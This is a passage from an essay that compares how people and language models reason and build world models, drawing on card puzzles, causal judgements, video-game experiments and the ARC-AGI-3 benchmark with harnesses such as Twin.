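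The same explanation covers another result. Only 31 per cent of people said that soup on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove. But when people were told that the soup got colder, 95 per cent correctly said that it had been on the table, not the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan treat these as two tests of the same knowledge. However, people have to guess in the first version whether anyone heated the soup, while in the second they know that nobody did.

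Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In one problem, Ali throws a bowling ball that was close by. The official answer is that the ball is still close, but fewer than 10 per cent of people agreed. In another, a painting to Ali's left is moved left. The official answer is that it is now on Ali's right, which seems to be a mistake, and the 70 per cent of people who said "left" were marked wrong. Errors like these lower the human score. They can also make people and models look more alike than they are, if both lose marks for the same sensible answer.

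Some errors can't be excused this way. Turning around wouldn't move a box from east to west, whatever reason Ali had for doing it.

### Switching off attention heads

To find out what makes models answer as people do, Studdiford and Lupyan examined their attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They wrote six variations of each problem. Three changed something that affects the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three changed something that shouldn't, such as "painting" to "vase". They then ran the model on the original problem but replaced the activity of one head with its activity during a variation, and measured

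change = margin before replacement − margin after replacement

where the margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin starts at 3. Activity from the "south" version lowers it to −1, a change of 4, while activity from the "vase" version lowers it to 2.5, a change of 0.5. This head responds mainly to the relation, so Studdiford and Lupyan would call it abstraction-sensitive. If the two changes were the other way round, they would call it content-sensitive.

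Gemma had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. When the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads, Gemma's correlation with human accuracy fell quickly. It was about 0.20 lower, on average, than when they switched off the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads. Across 15 models, the average difference was about 0.14. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads lowered the correlation no more than switching off heads at random.

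This is good evidence that the models' human-like pattern of answers depends more on content-sensitive heads. It is weaker evidence about how the models reason, because those heads are mostly in earlier layers, and switching them off disturbs everything the model computes afterwards. Doing so also reduced accuracy across the 15 models, so the answers may have become less human-like partly because the models could no longer process the story properly. Switching off random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

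The conclusion about people is inferred from similar answers, since nobody switched off anything in a human brain. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if models make human-like errors because they match patterns, people probably match patterns too. But two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, especially when one learned from the other's writing. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) suggest two explanations for such similarities. Models may copy bad inferences from human text, or both people and models may learn to rely on content because most situations they meet are familiar and believable.

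Studdiford and Lupyan's idea of pattern matching is also very broad, since it includes patterns "at various levels of abstraction". A person who recognised the pattern "turning around doesn't change compass directions" would get all the compass problems right, and it would be hard to say why that knowledge wasn't part of a world model.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish between competence, what a person knows, and performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should make the same distinction. A defender of human world models could therefore say that the people who got Studdiford and Lupyan's problems wrong had the knowledge to answer correctly but weren't paying attention.

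To check this, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and repeated the problems that people had got wrong. An error on the first attempt raised the odds of an error on the second nearly fourfold. People also wrote down their reasons, and some defended wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan give the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. They also describe repeating only the problems that people got wrong, so it is unclear what the fourfold increase is relative to.

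The retest makes careless guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. But it doesn't show that people lack the relevant knowledge, because competent people can make the same mistake every time. For example, someone who thinks Ali is about to heat the soup will probably think so again ten minutes later.

Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causal models, and that a person who makes the compass mistake can recognize it on reflection. But their experiment didn't test how readily people do this. For example, they could have told participants that turning around doesn't move north, then checked whether the mistake disappeared for boxes, paintings and cities together. If it did, that would be strong evidence for the connected knowledge that kleinbl00 describes.

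We should make the same allowance for models. Gemma had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, wrote more about the problems that people found harder and got most of them right.

### Four cards and a rule

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people reason better about some subjects than others. The best-known example is a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"?

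You need to turn over the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number. Only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got this right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021). Nearly half chose A and 4. Some still insisted that the 7 was unnecessary even after turning it over and finding an A, so people don't always recognise their mistakes on reflection.

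In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for under-age drinkers. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each card showed a person's drink on one side and age on the other.

| Letters and numbers | Drinks and ages | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes |
| K | Coke | No |
| 4 | 22 years old | No |
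| 7 | 16 years old | Yes |

This time 75 per cent of people chose the right cards, according to Nautilus. Most people who could solve one version couldn't solve the other, even though the two look the same.

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) point out in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* that familiarity doesn't explain why people do better with the bar rule than with the letter rule. People often fail with familiar subjects if the rule only describes something, and they often succeed with strange or abstract rules about what somebody must do. The tasks also differ in that the bar rule is in force and you look for people who break it, while with the letters you test whether the rule is true. People therefore seem to have a fairly general skill at catching rule-breakers, rather than a rule of thumb for bars, but they don't extend it to testing claims.

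In the version with letters, many people may just choose the cards that the rule mentions. Psychologists call this matching bias, and it is clearly a heuristic. It gives the right answer if the rule says that a vowel never has an even number behind it, because the A and the 4 are then the cards that could break the rule. About 60 per cent of people solve versions like that.

Sperber and colleagues attribute people's card choices to how they understand language. They argue that a listener works out the most obvious consequences of a statement, stops once these make the statement seem worth saying, and chooses the cards that would test those consequences. They predicted that the right wording could make people succeed whatever the subject matter, and four experiments supported this. *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) applies the same explanation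 to rules containing "must". The explanation also fits the stove problems, where people seem to ask why anyone would mention the stove.

The usual mistake is also less serious than it looks. Suppose that the A and the 7 each have a 50 per cent chance of breaking the rule, independently of each other. Someone who checks only the A will misjudge the rule only if the A obeys it and the 7 doesn't, which happens 25 per cent of the time. *From is to ought, and back* explains that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater went further, interpreting the rule as a statement about how probable an even number is when there is a vowel. On that interpretation, the usual choices need not be irrational.

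### Language models and the card puzzle

Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of the puzzle to people and to several older models, including GPT-3.5. Each had to choose exactly two cards. People did little better than chance overall. The slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models also did better with realistic rules and were generally more accurate than the people. But the models made different mistakes. They chose the matching cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply, such as the K.

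In a second test, people and models judged whether arguments were logically valid. For example, "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors" is invalid, and most people can see that. If you replace "are professors" with "write essays", the argument is still invalid, but people are much more likely to accept it because the conclusion is true, and the models had the same bias.

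Newer models solve most of these card puzzles, but the effect of content persists. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 80 rules about what people must or mustn't do and 80 arbitrary descriptive rules. Every model did better on the first kind. The largest version of OpenAI's gpt-oss solved all of the first kind and 70 per cent of the second. Even the lower score is far above the success rate of people on the letter version, which is usually about 10 per cent, though Abe and colleagues didn't test people on the same problems as the models.

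### Two possible causes

In some other comparisons, models follow abstract rules more strictly than people do. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 questions about an effect with two possible causes. The questions were set in stories about economics, the weather or society. The stories didn't state how strong each cause was, so no answer was exactly right, but researchers could still check whether the answers formed a sensible pattern.

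Suppose your lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could be responsible. If you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because you no longer need it to explain the wet grass. This is called explaining away. Dettki and colleagues measured it as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present. The difference was only about 10 percentage points in people and much larger in most of the models.

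They described each person's or model's answers with a formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it isn't, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. The best-fitting formula for people generally had weaker causes and a larger b than the formulas for the models. Most models attributed the effect almost entirely to the causes in the story, while people allowed for others.

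This may be one reason people's explaining away is weak. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each have a 50 per cent chance of occurring and, when they occur, an 80 per cent chance of wetting the lawn.

| | Chance of rain if the sprinkler was off | Chance of rain if it was on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else wets the lawn (b = 0) | 100% | 55% | 45 points |
| Something else may wet it (b = 0.3) | 74% | 53% | 21 points |

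If dew or a leaking hose could also have wet the grass, knowing whether the sprinkler was on is weaker evidence about whether it rained. People who allow for this use knowledge that the story leaves out, as they may also do with the stew. A reasoner that considers only the stated causes gives tidier answers to the puzzle but would be too confident about a real lawn.

People made another error that is harder to defend. They tended to think one cause was more likely when the other was present, even before they knew whether the effect had occurred, although the problem treated the two causes as independent. Most of the models didn't do this. One formula also predicted several models' answers to questions left out of the fitting at least as well as it predicted the students' answers, so those models' judgements were at least as consistent as the students' on this task.

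Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the problems, such as a line from the sociology story in a problem about the weather. Explaining away became weaker in many of the models, and their answers fitted the formula less well. Most of this effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

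## Learning an unfamiliar game

Soup, lamps and sprinklers are so familiar that people can answer many questions about them by remembering similar situations. kleinbl00's best argument is that people also bring a lifetime's knowledge to unfamiliar situations, so someone who knows chess can make a fair guess at three-dimensional chess. Video games are a good way to test this because researchers can redraw the pictures to remove one kind of knowledge at a time without changing the rules.

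### What players already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Nobody told the players any of this. There were different versions of the game, each played by a separate group of 120 people.

| Version | Average time in minutes | Average number of deaths |
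|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Dummy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these clues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and the door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. So many people gave up on the last version that the researchers had to raise the pay, and many players said they could finish it only by memorising it.

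People clearly use knowledge from outside a game to play it. In a simpler game, they needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without. A learned model that taught itself the same game by trial and error needed about 4 million actions either way, because it had no knowledge for the pictures to call on. (It is a poor stand-in for a language model, which has read a great deal about keys, doors and video games.)

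Much of what the players knew consisted of heuristics, such as "keys open doors" and "things that look alike behave alike". The most valuable one seems to have been that anything that stands out from its background is worth investigating. Players did worse when the pictures were misleading, with ice creams in place of spikes and a fire in place of a ladder, than when the pictures were uninformative. Some of this knowledge probably came from other video games rather than from life in general, but the experiment didn't try to separate the two.

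### The general and the doctor

A key in a game looks like a key, so players can easily see which knowledge applies. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested what happens when the old situation and the new one look nothing alike. They asked students to solve a problem about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

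Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and only small groups can pass safely. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all arrive together.

In one experiment, students memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the medical problem. Only 3 of the 15 who got no hint solved it, and probably just one of them had used the story. The two groups remembered the story equally well. In another experiment, 8 per cent of students who had read no story solved the problem.

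Gick and Holyoak then made the connection easier to notice by leaving out the irrelevant stories. Before getting a hint, 43 per cent of the students solved the problem, and 76 per cent had solved it by the end. Students who read about the general in the middle of working on the medical problem were no more likely than the others to see the connection.

These groups were small, but later studies found similar results. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 per cent of people typically solve the problem without a story and 30 per cent with one, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that people did significantly better with a hint.

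The students had the relevant knowledge and could apply it, but most of them didn't notice that it was relevant. Fodor thought no collection of narrow mechanisms could explain the ability to notice relevance, and people are rather bad at it when the resemblance is only in the structure. The students who failed to connect the curved hose with the curved tube had the same difficulty. Gick and Holyoak suggest that memorising a story's exact words may have led people to store it in too much detail to see what it had in common with the medical problem. That may be so, but people rarely get a hint outside the laboratory, and they usually have to find the useful memory among many thousands rather than among three.

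### One puzzle in three disguises

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves three discs of different sizes between three pegs. Psychologists have disguised this puzzle as stories about monsters holding globes. In the Move version, monsters pass globes to one another, while in the Change version, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. The rules of all three puzzles correspond exactly.

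| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player moves | A disc | A globe | A monster, to a different globe size |
| Where it can be | On one of three pegs | With one of three monsters | At one of three globe sizes |
| What can leave a place | The smallest disc there | The largest globe there | The largest monster there |
| Where it can't go | To a peg with a smaller disc | To a monster with a larger globe | To a size that a larger monster has |

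All three versions have the same 27 possible arrangements, and the same moves connect them. Someone who grasped the structure and had unlimited memory would find the versions equally easy. But Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) report in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* that people took about twice as long on the Change version as on the Move version. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon had tested a wider range of disguised versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the ordinary puzzle.

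Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute most of the difference to the limits of working memory. With real discs, you can see which one is on top. In the Change version, you have to imagine a globe at its new size, keep that in mind, and compare it with another monster's globe. People spent most of their time making slow moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started. Once they had practised the rules enough to plan two moves at a time, they finished in about a minute. *Thinking With a Mouse* supports this explanation by reporting that people solved the Change version in half the time when they could move things around directly instead of using pencil and paper.

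Solving one version of a puzzle doesn't help much at first with another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had practised the Move version showed no benefit the first time they tried a Change version, but they did by the third.

People may still be able to form a general model of the puzzle, but their success depends heavily on how it is presented. Critics often treat the same dependence in a language model as a sign that it has no real understanding.

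### Games without instructions

Learning a new game usually involves both kinds of transfer, since some of its objects look familiar and others resemble familiar things only in structure. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of such games. Each is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click the mouse, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones.

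The score for each level depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person playing for the first time:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

h is the person's number of actions and a is the system's. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 0.25, and an unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, and the total runs from 0 to 100. The score counts only actions, so a system can compute for hours between moves without losing points. That is partly why ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows cost alongside performance.

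Language models did very badly at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reports spring 2026 scores of 0.43 for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.7 on games that the organisers keep private. Much better systems appeared within months, and researchers could then compare how people and models succeed, rather than only whether they do.

### Thinking aloud

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to say everything they were thinking while they played the 25 public games. The study covers 144 completed games by 64 people. For comparison, the researchers collected the actions and written reasoning of language models, most of which worked inside a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, a memory and a procedure to follow.

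The researchers listed 354 rules in the games' code, such as "clicking a green support removes it". They recorded when each rule first took effect and when the player first showed they understood it.

| | People | Language models with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules understood before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3% to 11.3% |
| Average number of actions between a rule's first effect and understanding it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
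| Completed games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Completed games with a rough description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions that explored without any hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |

The models anticipated more of the rules than people did, and used analogies almost as often. If kleinbl00 were right, people would have been far better at anticipating rules and at using knowledge from elsewhere. One person guessed that an object was a pipe for teleporting, as in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another compared a different game to the light-switching puzzle Lights Out.

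People more often described a rule roughly. One player said that an enemy followed the player's path, but didn't work out how long it waited before each move. This was enough to plan a detour to lure it away. In the same game, a model described a patrolling enemy by listing five row numbers and stating that it returned after eight moves. The player's description leaves out information, as a heuristic does, but it still seems to be a useful world model, because it describes how the enemy moves and can be used to predict how it will respond to a new path.

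The comparison has some weaknesses. People don't say everything they think, so some may have understood a rule long before they mentioned it. The researchers also told them to explain themselves in detail rather than finish quickly. Some of the harnesses require a model to write its ideas as precise code, which would make rough descriptions rarer. The human figures cover only completed games, so they leave out anyone who never worked out the rules. A language model made most of the judgements about who had understood what, although the researchers agreed with 97 of the 100 they checked.

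The models' records contained 593 firm but mistaken conclusions across 119 games, compared with 15 across 144 games in the people's records. This difference may again reflect how much the models write down. Both groups later corrected about three quarters of these mistakes.

### The same games inside a brain scanner

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, compared people with models that had no special harness. The study used existing recordings of 32 people who had learned simple grid games while a scanner measured their brain activity. The objects were coloured squares, so their appearance gave no clues. Eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer, then played the games from text descriptions.

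The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Botos and colleagues measured how far each system's results were from people's, on a scale where zero means the two sets of results have the same spread. The closest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28. Two systems that learned each game from scratch by trial and error scored above 3.

People were better than the models at using what they had learned. When they won a level again, they typically needed 32 steps, while the models needed between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route even when their written reasoning had included a shorter one. Larger models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly at all. The chess experts similarly kept returning to a famous checkmate when a quicker one was available.

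People won 75 per cent of their levels, and the models won between 11 and 65 per cent. These figures aren't quite comparable, because people had one minute for each level and then moved on, whereas a model had to win twice in a row to reach the next level. The models had also received some general advice about how grid games work.

The researchers next showed each model the positions people had seen and tried to predict the people's brain activity from the model's internal activity. The predictions were roughly ten times better than those based on the trial-and-error systems. But the correlations for the best models were only 0.07 to 0.10 in the visual areas where they did best, so they accounted for at most 1 per cent of the variation. Brain scans are noisy, and studies of people listening to stories find similarly low correlations.

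The result is also weak evidence about learning. The models weren't playing or reasoning at the time, and cutting their record of earlier positions to a tenth of its length made almost no difference. So the models seem to represent what is on the screen in a somewhat human way, but the scans don't show whether they work out the rules as people do.

### Writing the rules as a program

One way to test whether a system has a model of a game is to make it write the model down. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that requires a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do this as a Python program. The program predicts the next position from a given position and action, and decides whether a position counts as winning.

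The program starts by predicting that nothing will ever change, and then the system repeats these steps:

1. It checks the program against a log of everything that has happened so far. For every recorded position s, action a and result s′, the program's prediction T must satisfy T(s, a) = s′.
2. If any prediction is wrong, the language model has to repair the program before it can make another move.
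3. Once the program reproduces the whole log, the system uses it to search for the shortest route to a win.
4. It plays that route one action at a time, and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict. The surprise goes into the log.

In one game, for example, clicking a tile changed its colour. The first version of the program got this wrong, so the language model added a rule that a click switches the tile between two colours. The program then matched the log, but the system still had not worked out how to win. It guessed that the tiles had to match a symbol in the middle of a card, found the clicks that would make them match, and completed the level.

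GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 without a harness. With Codex, OpenAI's standard harness for programming, it scored 61.1 and finished 13 of the 25 public games. With Twin it scored 93.3 and finished 23, and on those 23 it used on average about 0.6 times as many actions as people did. The 7.8 may not be strictly comparable with the other two scores, because Skoutnev and colleagues also quote it next to another model's result on the hidden games. The Codex and Twin scores are comparable, and they show a large benefit from Twin's full harness, which includes the program, the checks and the planning.

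Finding the rules was easier than finding the goal, because every action gives some evidence about the rules, but only a completed level shows what counts as winning. The system's first guess at the goal was still right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed. The language model had presumably been trained on enough games to predict what winning usually looks like, much as the players in Dubey and colleagues' study knew what to do with a key.

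Twin did worst on a game with a hidden countdown. Nothing on the screen showed the timer, so a program that used only the current position couldn't represent it. Twin spent 647 actions on one level and scored 32.7 for the game, less than Codex got by trial and error.

### Does a program meet the standard?

The program does well on the four questions. It covers the whole game, in that it makes a prediction for any position and action. In 79 per cent of 10,392 new combinations, it predicted every square correctly. Its rules can't give conflicting answers, because it produces only one prediction for each case. It also still works after some changes, since the same program is used from one level to the next even though the layout differs. The guesses about goals draw on knowledge from outside the game.

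usualgerman could point out that the program is made of small rules. It is, but they all read and alter the same grid, so their effects combine. If the game's designers added a third colour, one edit to the rule about clicking would correct the predictions for every tile it governs. The program can also answer "what if" questions, which puts it near the top of Mitchell's scale. And there is no need to infer any of this from successful play, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because anybody can read the code.

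A program that reproduces the log can still be a poor model of the game. When Skoutnev and colleagues tested each finished program on actions the system had never tried, the share it predicted correctly ranged from 98.8 per cent in one game to 9.9 per cent in another. A program that scores near the low end is closer to a list of past cases than to a model of the game.

kleinbl00 could make two better objections. One is that the program is outside the network, just as a weather simulation is outside the meteorologist's head. Twin shows that a language model can build a world model, not that it already had one inside it. People had also designed the procedure that forced it to check its work.

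The other objection is that Twin doesn't keep what it learns. It begins every game with an empty log and a program that predicts that nothing will change, so anything it learned about tiles in one game is unavailable in the next. kleinbl00's claim was about a single body of knowledge that grows over a lifetime. A language model has broad knowledge that carries over from game to game, but Twin doesn't add to it. Human players do remember previous games, although the experiments on the radiation problem suggest that they often won't think of the one that would help.

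Systems that don't require a written program can also succeed. Skoutnev and colleagues describe a rival system, Prime Agent, which lets a model revise its own instructions and memory but doesn't require it to build a model of the game. Prime Agent scored 78.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.5 with the newer Claude Opus 5. Another rival system provides a complete, searchable record of the game, and some of the models using it started writing world models without being told to.

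According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho had scored 100 per cent on the public games by the end of July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can delegate writing and testing a world model to a helper. The public games no longer separate the best systems from people. The hidden games are a harder test because nobody can adjust a harness to suit them. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 on a hidden set in July without an explicit world model. That is far below a person's score but far above the results from the spring.

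### How many examples does a rule take?

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network can learn the rules of a new game in its weights, without writing them down. The small network, with 35 million weights, first learned from recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. It then went through recordings of a new game, predicting each next position and adjusting its weights after every move.

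Most of the grid stays the same from one move to the next, so a program that copies the last position gets 98.8 per cent of the squares right. Onoda and colleagues therefore scored the network only on the squares that a particular rule had just changed. They followed 69 rules in 20 games and counted each occurrence of a rule as one exposure. A rule counted as learned once the average of all its scores so far reached 70 per cent and stayed there. If the first six scores were 20, 50, 80, 90, 100 and 100, the average would pass 70 at the sixth exposure.

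The network learned only one in five of the rules within ten exposures, half within 36, and 62 per cent within 100. Onoda and colleagues note that people can learn to play an unfamiliar game within minutes or a few hundred actions, although nobody gave people this exact test.

A network with no earlier training failed to learn 76 per cent of the rules, compared with 31 per cent for the network first trained on other games. So the trained network, like Dubey and colleagues' players, used its earlier experience. It also needed to keep learning, because a version whose weights stayed fixed failed on 96 per cent of the rules.

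The network seems to have learned the rules within a game largely separately. When Onoda and colleagues removed every example of one rule from the training data, the rest of the game did little to help the network predict that rule. It also predicted a familiar movement from a new place better than a movement in a new direction. A person who has seen a piece move up when they press one arrow key will usually guess what the other three do. This network's knowledge fits kleinbl00's description of a bag better than Twin's program does.

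Better knowledge of the rules did improve play. Onoda and colleagues combined the network with a simple program that explores a game by trying actions whose results look new. Within 1,000 actions, its score rose from 0.17 to 0.52 out of 100. When they replaced the network with a perfect model of each game, the score was still only 1.44, and the explorer never completed a level in four of the 20 games. It could predict the result of every action exactly, but had no way to tell which result to aim for.
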